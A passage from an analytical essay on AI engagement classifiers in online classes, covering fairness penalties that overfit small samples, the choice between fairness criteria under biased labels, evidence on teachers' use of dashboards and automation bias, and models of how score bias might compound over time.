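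To choose λ, they tried several values on nine validation students kept out of training. They accepted only values that raised the overall error by no more than 0.02, and preferred those that narrowed the gap most consistently over ten training runs. They chose 0.7 for gender and 0.8 for age, then tested the models on nine other students.

This penalty has two weaknesses even when it works as intended. A model can narrow the gap by doing worse on the group it served best, without doing better on the other. The penalty also ignores the direction of errors. If a classifier scores every woman 0.3 too high and every man 0.3 too low, the errors are the same size and the penalty is zero, but the teacher sees a difference of 0.6 between equally engaged women and men.

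### The gap came back with new students

The gender gap fell by three quarters for the validation students, but rose for the test students. The age gap followed the same pattern.

| Average over ten training runs | Validation, no penalty | Validation, with penalty | Test, no penalty | Test, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Error for the worse-served gender | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.296 |
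| Age gap | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| Error for the worst-served age group | 0.352 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.348 |

On the validation students, the gender penalty narrowed the gap mostly by raising the error for the better-served gender, from 0.276 to 0.289. The error for the worse-served gender fell by only 0.002. The age penalty helped more, since over half of the reduction in the gap came from lower error in the worst-served group. On the test students, the penalty raised the error for the worst-served group in both models.

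The gender gap on the test students rose by about half the usual variation between training runs, so the rise is not good evidence that the penalty does harm. The penalty narrowed the gap in four of the ten runs, about as many as expected by chance.

Fragkiadakis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the students. The age penalty narrowed the age gap for validation students in nine of the ten divisions, but for test students in only two. The gender penalty narrowed the gender gap for validation students in six divisions and for test students in three. Although the penalties usually failed to narrow the gaps for test students, overall error on those students fell slightly on average.

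### Why nine students are too few

The 15,636 test samples came from only nine students, three of them men. Replacing one of those men with another whose error was 0.1 higher would have raised the men's average by 0.033, which is more than any gender gap in the table.

If individual students' errors typically differ from their group's average by 0.05, a test with three men and six women would show an average gender gap of about 0.028 by chance, even with a classifier that was equally accurate for both. Every gender gap in the table is smaller than that. The 0.05 figure is a modest assumption, since the average errors for age groups in the test ranged from about 0.20 to 0.33. Researchers would need about 130 men and 130 women to bring the chance gap down to 0.005, the value reported for the validation students.

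*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the usual measures of difference between groups, including the gap between the groups with the best and worst results, come out too large on average, especially when some groups are small. Lum and colleagues tested a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns over $50,000. The standard method indicated with high confidence that the model recognized high earners better in some racial and age groups than in others. After correcting for chance variation, they could no longer rule out that the model recognized high earners equally well in every group. They warn that developers who trust inflated gaps may give up accuracy to fix a problem that does not exist.

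The same problem affects training. When the age model compares one student from each of the four age groups, most of the gap in errors may come from how those students happen to behave on camera. The penalty then pushes the model to equalize errors between individuals, and what it learns about them may not apply to other students of the same age.

The researchers also tried several values of λ and kept one that worked well for the nine validation students, so some of the improvement on those students was probably due to chance and did not carry over to the test students.

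Similar failures have occurred in other fields. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three fairness penalties on records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With each penalty, the model was fairer on its training data than on new data, especially when there was little training data. This discrepancy was sometimes twice as large as with no penalty. *FRAPPE* (2023) trained a model on census data with a fairness penalty that used group membership for only 0.1% of the people. The gap between groups soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on new data.

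*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, in face recognition and medical imaging, calculating the penalty on a separate set of people made fairness on the final test worse in every case. The separate set was meant to provide labels the model couldn't memorize, but the model apparently adapted to that set as well.

More students would help, particularly from the smaller groups. Laakom and colleagues derived a limit on how far fairness in training can differ from fairness on new data, and part of it depends on the group sizes n₀ and n₁ through

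1 / (n₀ + 2) + 1 / (n₁ + 2)

Fragkiadakis and colleagues trained on 27 women and 12 men, which gives 0.106. Adding ten women would lower this to 0.097, and adding ten men instead would lower it to 0.076. The result is only a rough guide here because it applies to demographic parity rather than to error gaps. Still, it suggests that a developer with money for ten more volunteers should recruit men.

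### Should every group get the same scores?

Thiering and colleagues prefer demographic parity, the same distribution of scores for every group, because nobody knows why the women in DAiSEE got higher engagement labels. But demographic parity is not the safe choice under that uncertainty, because it forces the classifier to make mistakes if the groups really differ.

Suppose 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men are engaged. A perfect classifier would score 80 women and 60 men as engaged, but demographic parity forbids this because it requires equal rates for both groups. If the classifier instead scores 70 of each as engaged, it wrongly scores at least 10 engaged women as disengaged and at least 10 disengaged men as engaged. The teacher then gets needless alerts about those women and misses those men, who needed help.

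No other number avoids the problem. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ difference in the true shares engaged

In this example, the two error rates must add up to at least 20% no matter how good the classifier is, so a developer can only choose which group the errors affect.

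*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that demographic parity also allows a classifier to be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another, provided it selects the same proportion of each. If 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men are engaged, a classifier could identify all the engaged women correctly and label 60 randomly chosen men as engaged. It would satisfy parity, but on average it would wrongly label 24 of the 40 disengaged men as engaged.

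Hardt and colleagues propose a different requirement, equalized odds, under which men and women with the same true engagement should have the same chance of each score. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement. Unlike the error gap, equalized odds also takes into account whether scores are too high or too low. For example, a classifier would violate it by scoring engaged men too low more often than engaged women.

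However, calculating equalized odds and the error gap correctly requires the students' true engagement, and developers have only labels. Suppose now that 60 women and 60 men are engaged, but raters mistake 20 disengaged women for engaged ones, so that 80 women and 60 men are labeled engaged, as before. A classifier that copies these labels perfectly has no measured error for either group, so its error gap is zero and it appears to satisfy equalized odds. But it scores those 20 disengaged women as engaged, so the teacher gets alerts about all 40 disengaged men and only 20 of the 40 disengaged women.

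The table shows the fewest mistakes each policy can make in the two situations. In both, raters labelled 80 women and 60 men as engaged.

| Students scored as engaged | If the labels are right | If 60 women and 60 men are really engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80 women and 60 men, copying the labels | None | 20 women too high |
| 70 women and 70 men | 10 women too low, 10 men too high | 10 women and 10 men too high |
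| 60 women and 60 men | 20 women too low | None |

Demographic parity can undo the raters' bias, as the last row shows, but only if the developer also picks the right number of students to score as engaged. Scoring 70 students in each group as engaged also satisfies parity, but it gives 20 students the wrong score.

Biased labels can even make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared the gap between groups measured against deliberately corrupted labels with the true gap. The task was to mark out regions in pictures, some of them photographs of faces. When corruption in the face data rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who trained a model to close the measured gap could have increased the true one.

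The best argument for demographic parity is that a developer can check it by counting scores, without any labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, modelled decisions based on labels that wrongly mark down some members of a disadvantaged group. Rules trained on those labels to satisfy demographic parity still satisfied it on correctly labelled data, whereas rules trained to satisfy equalized odds violated that criterion. But a rule can satisfy parity and still be inaccurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) finds demographic parity inadequate for recovering the most accurate classifier when the training labels are biased.

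A narrower requirement, equal opportunity, can be met under certain conditions even when the labels are biased. It requires that people who deserve the favourable outcome, here a score of "engaged", have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. If raters overlook one engaged man in four at random, the men they label as engaged are still a fair sample of all engaged men. A classifier that recognizes 80% of those men should also recognize about 80% of the engaged men the raters missed. By the same reasoning, if raters label some disengaged women as engaged at random, the women still labelled disengaged are a fair sample of all disengaged women. In that case, developers should compare how often the classifier detects disengaged men and disengaged women.

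These arguments depend on the raters' mistakes being random within each group. If raters overrate the engagement of women only when they smile, the women they label as disengaged will mostly be unsmiling, and the classifier's detection rate for those women may not apply to disengaged women who smile.

### Data that could settle the choice

More labels of the same kind would not show which fairness requirement suits DAiSEE. Hardt and colleagues proved that the statistics on groups, outcomes and scores can be identical in situations where different ideas of fairness are appropriate. For an independent measure, researchers could interrupt students at random moments, ask whether they were following the lesson, and check their answers with short questions about the last few minutes.

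If men and women are equally engaged, the difference in DAiSEE's labels is the raters' error, and demographic parity (equal distributions of scores for both groups) would be a sensible target for that dataset. If women are more engaged by as much as the labels suggest, developers should aim for equal errors instead. If women are more engaged, but by less than the labels suggest, neither target is right, and developers need to correct the labels first.

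Such a study would need many more women than the 32 in DAiSEE. If the share of time a student is engaged typically varies by 30 percentage points from one student to another, researchers would need about 140 men and 140 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups.

The difference in engagement between women and men might also vary between courses. Women could be more engaged in one course, equally engaged in another and less engaged in a third. A classifier trained to give both groups the same distribution of scores would be wrong in two of these courses, but one whose errors against a sound measure were small and equal for both groups could be right in all three. Developers should therefore collect the independent measure in several courses. They should also report overestimates and underestimates separately, for students whose data were not used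 to train the classifier or choose λ.

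## What teachers do with engagement scores

A score can help a student only if the teacher responds to it well. The evidence that teachers do so comes from schools, mostly from studies of dashboards built on software logs. In some of these classrooms, teachers who saw the data gave more help or directed it better. But in experiments on grading and reading medical images, experts failed to correct a machine's mistakes and made too little use of its good advice. None of this evidence comes from observing teachers use webcam scores in live online classes.

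### One teacher with an engagement display

The closest test is Intel's semester-long study, *Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology* (2019). Intel's researchers built a camera-based tool that estimates students' engagement as they work, so that the teacher can help a student who is about to lose interest. They tried it with one teacher in two physical classrooms, using a quasi-experiment (a comparison without random assignment) and a case study of the classrooms' social and physical surroundings.

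With the tool, the teacher gave students more scaffolding (temporary support with work they could not yet do alone), and the students were less bored. Both effects were statistically significant, but neither is a gain in learning. *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies* (D'Mello, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, covering about 19,000 students, that found a modest correlation of −0.24 between boredom and academic outcomes. Boredom would then account for about 6% of the variation in those outcomes, so even a real drop in boredom might improve marks only slightly.

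The bigger limitation is that the study had only one teacher. Significance tests on students can show that these two classes changed, but not how other teachers would respond to the same display. If only one teacher in twenty would give more help after seeing engagement scores, a study of one teacher would still have a 5% chance of picking one of them, so a single success can't rule out a share that low at the usual 5% significance level. Eight successes with eight teachers would rule out any share below about 69%. A teacher who agrees to work with researchers for a semester is also likely to be keener than most.

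The study shows that a teacher can use engagement estimates to help students, which supporters of scoring had mostly assumed. D'Mello, who co-authored it, nevertheless advises against using such measures continually or to evaluate students or teachers, and points out that most of them come from a small number of students recorded over one or two class sessions. D'Mello prefers using them to improve learning software after the fact and to let the software itself re-engage a student, neither of which requires a teacher to watch a live score.

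### Smart glasses that show who is stuck

The best experiment on live data for teachers used Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose students practise on tutoring software. Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe it in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*. Through the glasses, the teacher sees a symbol above each student's head. One symbol marks a student who has done nothing in the software for two minutes, and another marks a student who is unlikely to master a skill without help. The symbols are based on the software's own logs, not on an engagement classifier.

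The researchers randomly assigned 18 middle-school maths classes, taught by eight teachers, to one of three conditions. The teacher had either no glasses, glasses that could show a student's screen from a distance but gave no analysis, or the full version. Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with the software for two lessons and took another test. The researchers analysed results for 286 students, excluding 57 who had missed a day.

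Students learned most when their teacher had the full version. This design separates two possible causes of the gain:

total gain = gain from wearing the plain glasses + extra gain from the analysis

More than half of the total gain came from the plain glasses, according to The Hechinger Report. Students worked harder and were less likely to cheat the software when they saw their teacher wearing the device. The researchers, quoted in Tes, suggested that the cause may be "students' awareness that a teacher is monitoring their activities in the software". Holstein expects this part of the gain to fade as the novelty wears off.

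Any trial of webcam scores needs a control group, such as a class where the cameras run but the teacher sees no scores. Otherwise, if students sit up because a camera is on, the scores could appear to be helping the teacher.

The analysis itself had an effect, probably by changing which students teachers spent time with. Location sensors in the glasses showed that teachers with the full version spent much more time with students who had done badly on the first test. Those students improved more than similar students in the other two conditions, while students who had started with high scores did neither better nor worse. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study averaged only six classes per condition and included only two lessons of practice. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes plans for a larger study of a similar tool in 60 maths classrooms with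 about 1,200 students.

Holstein and Aleven credit part of the result to how they designed the glasses. They asked teachers what "superpowers" they would want, then refined Lumilo in four pilot studies with 14 teachers, checking each time whether the glasses directed teachers to the students who needed them. Teachers said they already learned a lot from students' faces and posture, so the glasses had to let them keep watching the class. In one lesson, Lumilo flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling and learned of a break-up the weekend before.

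An online teacher with an engagement score has much less information than a teacher using Lumilo in a classroom. A low score is inferred from a student's face or posture, whereas two minutes without a click is a record of what the student did. Teachers using Lumilo could also walk over, look at the work and leave, and these visits lasted 24 seconds on average. On a video call, the teacher has to send a private message, which the student may not read, or speak to the student in front of everyone. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), one of the nine maths teachers interviewed stressed the value of helping students discreetly, so that they don't lose face.

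### Feedback after a look at the dashboard

Teachers can also change the kind of help they give. For *The equalizing effect of teacher dashboards on feedback in K-12 classrooms*, Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar (2021) sent observers to 35 arithmetic lessons in Dutch primary schools. Pupils did exercises on tablets, and a dashboard showed the teacher their answers and progress. The observers noted each piece of feedback a teacher gave to an individual pupil and whether the teacher had just looked at the dashboard. They distinguished task feedback, about whether the answer is right, from process feedback, about how the pupil approaches the work. Earlier research had found process feedback more effective.

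| | After looking at the dashboard | Without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 210 | 162 |
| Task feedback | 44% | 85% |
| Process feedback | 48% | 12% |

The most likely explanation for this large difference is that the dashboard made progress easy to see, while the details of a pupil's mistakes were on a separate screen. If so, what a display shows most prominently affects how teachers respond. A display of engagement levels, which doesn't show anything about the work, might prompt remarks such as "pay attention" more than explanations.

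The evidence for the "equalizing effect" in the paper's title is weaker. Without the dashboard, 94% of the feedback teachers gave low-ability pupils was task feedback, compared with 75% for high-ability pupils. With it, they gave all ability groups a similar mix. But the correlation between ability and type of feedback was −0.15 without the dashboard and −0.08 with it. The researchers tested each correlation separately, and only the first was significant. Judging by the reported p-values, the 0.07 difference could easily be chance, so the dashboard did not detectably change how teachers divided their feedback among the ability groups.

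The study also compares moments within the same lessons, and teachers chose when to look at the dashboard, so they may have looked mainly when students needed process feedback anyway. Knoop-van Campen and colleagues call for a comparison with lessons taught without a dashboard, which would settle this.

StrongMind (2018), an education company that tested its own dashboard, reports higher average final grades and fewer disengaged students after teachers got it. One version ranked students by risk, as estimated by machine learning. The ranking did not bring larger gains to the lowest-performing students, whom it was meant to help. A company has reasons to publish good news about its product, so this negative result is more credible than the positive one. It also differs from the Lumilo result, possibly because Lumilo showed teachers the errors a student had just made, while teachers cannot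 tell from a student's rank what to do.

In the Dutch lessons, teachers gave an average of about 11 pieces of individual feedback in 50 minutes, six of them after looking at the dashboard. A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate could raise over a thousand alerts in that time, probably far more than a teacher could act on, so the display's designer decides which ones reach the teacher.

### Dashboards that show emotions

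Newer dashboards give teachers more to interpret. Possaghi, Vesin and colleagues built one that reports eight states, including engagement, stress and happiness, from sensor data such as facial expressions and heart rate (*Integrating multi‑modal learning analytics dashboard in K‑12 education*, 2025). They tried it in two school classrooms where pupils worked together on programming projects. These projects have no fixed sequence of right answers, so a teacher would learn little from a log of correct and incorrect answers.

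The instructors found that the dashboard made them more aware of how pupils were experiencing the activity and helped them decide what to do. They also had trouble interpreting the data, worried about pupils' privacy and found that the dashboard added to their work. With eight states for each of 25 pupils, a teacher has 200 readings to follow, all of which can change while the teacher is talking to one group.

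These results come from instructors' impressions and pupils' questionnaires. They show that some teachers find such a display useful, but not that its readings were accurate or that pupils learned more. A teacher who feels better informed by a wrong reading would give the same favourable answers. Possaghi and colleagues present sensor data as less biased than pupils' self-reports. This is hard to accept without a check, because emotion-recognition programs make larger errors for students with darker skin.

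Studies in this field often stop at collecting feedback from users. *Developing a multimodal classroom engagement analysis dashboard for higher-education* evaluated its dashboard, which uses faces and posture, only by asking undergraduate and graduate students what they thought of the design. Possaghi and colleagues cite reviews that found most dashboards for teachers never get beyond a prototype. Holstein and Aleven cite other reviews that found developers often start from the technology they have rather than from what teachers need, and that teachers then struggle to act on the result.

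### Teachers and wrong grades

Teachers can use engagement scores safely only if they notice when the scores are wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make them less likely to notice. The best evidence about this bias in teachers comes from grading. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, publishing their plan before collecting the data.

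Each teacher saw one piece of student work in a subject they taught, with a list showing which of its five parts were correct. They also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. For half the teachers, the work had four correct parts and deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, it had one correct part and deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also decided at random whether to tell the teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teacher then gave a mark of their own, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

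gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it would have a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (work deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

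When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the AI label than with the colleague label, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points (14%). When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval includes effects of 0.30 points in either direction. In a combined analysis, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

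A loss of 0.30 points out of 10 is small for a single piece of work. Most of the uncorrected error also had nothing to do with AI, since teachers left a gap of 1.38 points when they believed a colleague had made the mistake. Any suggested mark seems to have pulled them towards it, and the AI label made a harsh one pull somewhat harder. Teachers also ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too lenient, but it made no difference whether they thought it came from AI or a colleague.

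The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was larger among teachers under 51 (0.46), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). It was small and not significant among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the uncertainty ranges for some groups overlap. Still, these results give no reason to think that a school can rely on its most technically confident teachers to catch errors.

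The teachers' distrust of AI did not protect the students either. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and considered it somewhat unethical, but Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". A survey in which teachers say they would question an engagement score is therefore poor evidence that they would.

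The researchers' explanation is that harshness made the AI look competent. After grading, teachers rated whoever had suggested the mark on qualities such as ability and responsibility, and the researchers estimated how much of the label's effect passed through each rating:

indirect effect = effect of the AI label on the rating × effect of the rating on the gap

For harsh marks, the study attributes 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The two overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. In both scenarios, teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, so the AI label's effect on perceived ability was negative. The effect through ability can then be positive, as reported, only if teachers who thought more highly of the grader's ability left smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Adjusting for other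 variables might resolve this, but the finding that teachers left harsh AI marks standing is better supported than the reason given for it.

### Why an engagement score is harder to check

The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them. Goulas and colleagues chose this easy task so that any failure to correct the mark would reflect the teacher's attitude to its source rather than a lack of information. Nobody can give an online teacher a similar list for engagement. When a program rates a student as disengaged, she can check the rating only against a small picture of his face, if his camera is on, and her memory of how he usually behaves.

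Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on AI or trust their own judgment instead. The larger effect among humanities teachers fits the idea that people defer more when the criteria are vague. If so, engagement scores should worry us more than grades, because engagement is among the things teachers judge by the vaguest criteria.

A low score could also influence how a teacher interprets a student's expression. A teacher who has just read "low engagement" may take a blank face for boredom and treat it as confirmation, even though the score prompted that interpretation. Teachers can reread a student's answers if they doubt a mark, but by the time they question an engagement score, the moment it measured has passed.

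Checking a score is in one respect easier in a live class, because the teacher can ask the student. The harsh marks in the Greek experiment correspond to underestimated engagement, so if the same pattern held, automation bias would be most likely with low scores. A teacher can check a low score quickly with an open question, such as "Can you tell us how you'd start?", which tests whether the student was following. A teacher who says "Please pay attention" instead is assuming that the score is correct.

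The maths teachers whom Jin and colleagues interviewed thought a "doing well" signal was useful but seldom acted on it, apart from a quick check or a word of praise. They went to a student's desk when they saw signs that the student was inactive or misusing the software.

Teachers who check only the alerts would correct few mistakes, even if they judged every alert correctly. On the DAiSEE test clips, Abedi and Khan's classifier made 13 false alerts and 65 misses, so these checks would correct only 13 of its 78 mistakes, or one in six. Leaving the final decision to the teacher therefore gives limited protection, because most of this classifier's errors are misses, which don't produce an alert for the teacher to check.

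### Useful scores that teachers ignore

Experts can also give a machine's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations.

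Treating two related pieces of evidence as independent is a mistake that teachers could easily make, since the classifier and the teacher look at the same face. Take again a detector that flags 80% of disengaged students and 10% of the others, in a class where 6% are disengaged. An alert is eight times as likely for a disengaged student as for an engaged one. The teacher looks at the flagged student and sees a lowered head, which she knows to be five times as common among disengaged students. If the two signs were independent, she could multiply:

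odds of disengagement = (0.06 / 0.94) × 8 × 5 ≈ 2.55

This gives a probability of about 72%. But if the program raised the alert because the student's head was down, the teacher learns nothing new by looking at the student, and the probability stays at the 34% from the alert alone. If she still believed the 72% figure, she would be fairly sure of something that is probably false. A chat message or a quiz answer would be better evidence because the classifier did not use it.

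Some teachers barely use the data. In the Dutch lessons, three of the 35 teachers never gave feedback after looking at the dashboard, though all of them had worked with it for at least seven months. Ten others gave feedback only after looking at it. One lesson each is too little to call the three neglectful, since their pupils may have needed nothing that the dashboard could show. But the spread means that one teacher could almost ignore a tool that another uses to guide all individual help.

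Knoop-van Campen and colleagues describe four steps in which a teacher notices the data, asks a question about it, works out an answer and acts. The process can fail at any step, even if the score is accurate. A teacher who is sharing slides may not see the alert, or may see it and not know what a score of 1.8 means. She may understand it and still have no way of helping one student without stopping the lesson for 29 others.

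Ignoring scores is sometimes reasonable. If two in three alerts concern students who are following the lesson, a teacher who stops looking at them loses less than a designer might think. But she does harm if she keeps ignoring them in a class where most alerts are right. The Greek teachers deferred too much to harsh marks and the radiologists made too little use of predictions, so these experiments don't show which mistake would be more common with engagement scores. Researchers could test this directly by showing teachers recordings of online lessons with scores that are sometimes right, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, then comparing the teachers' decisions with what the students said they were doing.

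### Explanations, warnings and training

A remedy for over-reliance has to help teachers tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, and making them more suspicious of every score won't do that. With the same detector and 1,000 clips, a teacher gets 142 alerts, 48 of them correct. If a general warning leads her to dismiss half the alerts at random, 24 of the remaining 71 are correct, which is still 34%, and she misses half the students she could have helped. If better evidence instead let her dismiss 60 false alerts and only 5 correct ones, 43 of the remaining 77, or 56%, would be correct.

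Megalokonomou makes a similar point about warnings in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." People also need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. This is an informed opinion, not a result, because the Greek experiment did not include a warning.

Explanations can help or hinder people in judging a model's output. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of how a model made its predictions were worse at detecting and correcting its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. Teachers wearing Lumilo glasses, however, made good use of examples of a student's recent errors, which appeared next to the software's judgment that the student was struggling with a skill. They often used these examples to second-guess the software and look for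 a deeper cause.

The two findings are compatible because Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants saw how the model worked, while Lumilo's teachers saw the student's work, which they were trained to judge. For an engagement score, the equivalent of the student's work would be the behaviour behind the score, such as "looked away from the screen for 40 of the last 60 seconds". A teacher who has just asked the class to take notes can see why that score might be wrong. A heat map of the pixels that influenced a neural network would give her nothing to compare with what she knows. The video clip would be the best evidence, but a system can show it only if it keeps the recording, which Sümer and colleagues want deleted immediately.

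Showing teachers the program's confidence would help only if wrong scores reliably came with low confidence. Sadashiva and colleagues tested emotion programs and found that this was less true for students with darker skin.

Trials of several remedies are under way for grading. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered an experiment on whether context and explanations help teachers distinguish good AI advice from bad, and whether they add to teachers' workload. It measures separately how often teachers follow correct and wrong advice, which is the right approach because a single rate of agreement would mix the two. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, plan to compare teachers who grade with no AI, with AI but no training, and with AI and guidance on using it. They will also vary the student's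 name to see whether AI support reduces or increases bias. Both trials concern marks that a teacher can check against written work, so a remedy that succeeds there would still need to be tested with engagement scores.

In the Greek experiment, teachers who were confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI marks, so training that mainly makes teachers comfortable with a dashboard could make them defer more to its scores. Teachers would benefit more from practice on recorded lessons, with scores that include known errors of both kinds and feedback after each decision. A designer could also hide a student's score until the teacher has formed her own view of him, so that the score doesn't influence her first impression. This would suit a review after class better than a live lesson, where the score is meant to draw her attention to students she hasn't looked at.

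None of these remedies helps a student whom the classifier wrongly scores as engaged. A teacher could check a few unflagged students at random. In DAiSEE's test set, 65 of the 1,748 clips without an alert show a disengaged student, so at that rate she would find one in about every 27 checks. If 30% of clips showed disengagement and the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, she would find one in about every four. A one-minute question that everyone answers in writing would check the whole class at once, regardless of score.

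## Do errors in the scores grow over time?

Thiering and colleagues expect the harm from biased scores to build up the longer teachers see the scores. Some groups of students may miss out on help, while others may face frustrated teachers. They write that such effects can have a "compounding impact" and cite a technical report on Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for checking the fairness of AI systems. They make this argument in their introduction and do not test it.

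The nearest evidence comes from tutoring software, research on teachers' expectations and systems that predict dropout. It suggests that a lasting bias in the scores could widen the difference in engagement between groups of students for a while, but the difference would usually level off. How large it gets depends mostly on how much of it carries over from one period to the next.

### Three feedback loops

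In a feedback loop, a score changes what people do, which changes later scores. For example, if a student stops following the lesson but the score stays too high, the teacher gets no alert and doesn't step in to help. The student begins the next lesson already behind, finds it harder to follow and loses attention sooner. If the classifier responds to real changes at all, the score will eventually fall low enough to trigger an alert, which limits the loop. But a student whose scores are 0.3 of a level too high has to become 0.3 of a level less engaged than an accurately scored classmate before that happens.

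Teachers' expectations can create another feedback loop. If a program keeps scoring a student's engagement too low, his teacher may come to expect little of him. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* describes how such a teacher might shift attention, time and effort to other students, and how the student might lower his own expectations to match the teacher's. By the end of term, he may be as disengaged as the original score suggested, which would make the score look accurate even though it was wrong when the program produced it.

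Retraining creates the last feedback loop. Developers update classifiers with new data, some of which may come from classes where teachers and students had been seeing scores. If so, the new version partly learns to repeat the old version's mistakes. This is the only loop in which the classifier's error itself can grow. In the loops involving missed help and lowered expectations, the error may stay the same while its effects on students build up.

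Missed help and lowered expectations also harm different students. If a classifier scores men lower than equally engaged women, the women miss help and the men face low expectations. The two effects change the gap between the groups in opposite directions and could cancel out. A school that only compared men with women would then find nothing wrong, even if the scores had left both groups worse off.

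### How a constant bias could add up

A simple model shows what compounding would require. Suppose a classifier underestimates one group's engagement, relative to another's, by b. Let the gap be how far that group's true engagement has fallen behind, with both measured in standard deviations. Then

next gap = r × current gap + k × b

Here r is the share of the gap that lasts into the next period, and k is the loss of engagement that one unit of bias causes in one period. k is positive if low scores mainly lower teachers' expectations, and negative if they mainly bring useful help, in which case the other group falls behind instead.

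When r is between 0 and 1, the gap approaches a fixed size:

settled gap = k × b / (1 − r)

At that size, the new harm in each period only replaces the part of the old gap that fades.

This example uses b = 0.3, a realistic size for a group bias, and k = 0.2, so each period adds 0.06. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured k or r for engagement scores. If the two groups start equally engaged, the gap develops as follows.

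| | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| r = 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | no limit |
| r = 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 3.44 | no limit |

The gap grows without limit only if r is 1 or more, and even then only in theory, because a student can't be less than completely disengaged. If r is below 1, the gap levels off. Doubling the bias doubles its final size, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it five times as large.

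The same number, r, determines how long the harm lasts after a developer corrects the classifier's bias. Half the gap disappears within one period when r is 0.5, but this takes about seven periods when r is 0.9.

A single mistaken score is much less harmful than a repeated one. With r at 0.5, one period of bias causes a gap of 0.06, which shrinks to 0.03 and then 0.015 over the next two periods. If the bias continues, the gap settles at twice the initial effect, or at ten times the initial effect with r at 0.9. Evidence that one false impression fades therefore shows that r is below 1, but a bias repeated in every lesson could still be harmful.

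### Help that recurs and benefits that don't

The best evidence on missed help comes from Jin and colleagues, who followed 339 students in 14 maths classes at ten American schools in 2022–23. The students worked in physical classrooms with a tutoring program, which logged 1,437,055 of their actions. Teachers could press a button on a dashboard to record that they had helped a student individually. The researchers split the logs into lessons and noted whether each student had been idle for two minutes or more.

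Teachers recorded help in 2.6% of lessons for students they had not helped before and in 6.8% for students they had helped. Some of those previously helped students presumably needed more help. But earlier help still raised the odds of further help by a factor of 1.32 (95% interval 1.19 to 1.46) after the researchers allowed for idle time, late starts, class size and lasting differences between students and between classes. They call this "sticky" help. They then estimated how events in one lesson predicted events in the next.

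| In one lesson | In the next lesson | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 0.37 |
| Idling | Idling | 0.12 |
| Idling | Help | −0.10 |
| Help | Idling | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Help | New skills learned | 0.04 (not significant) |
| New skills learned | Help | −0.04 |

Some of this evidence supports the missed-help loop. If the same students tend to keep getting help, a biased score in the first weeks of a course could affect who gets help long afterwards. Students who were idle in one lesson were also slightly less likely to get help in the next.

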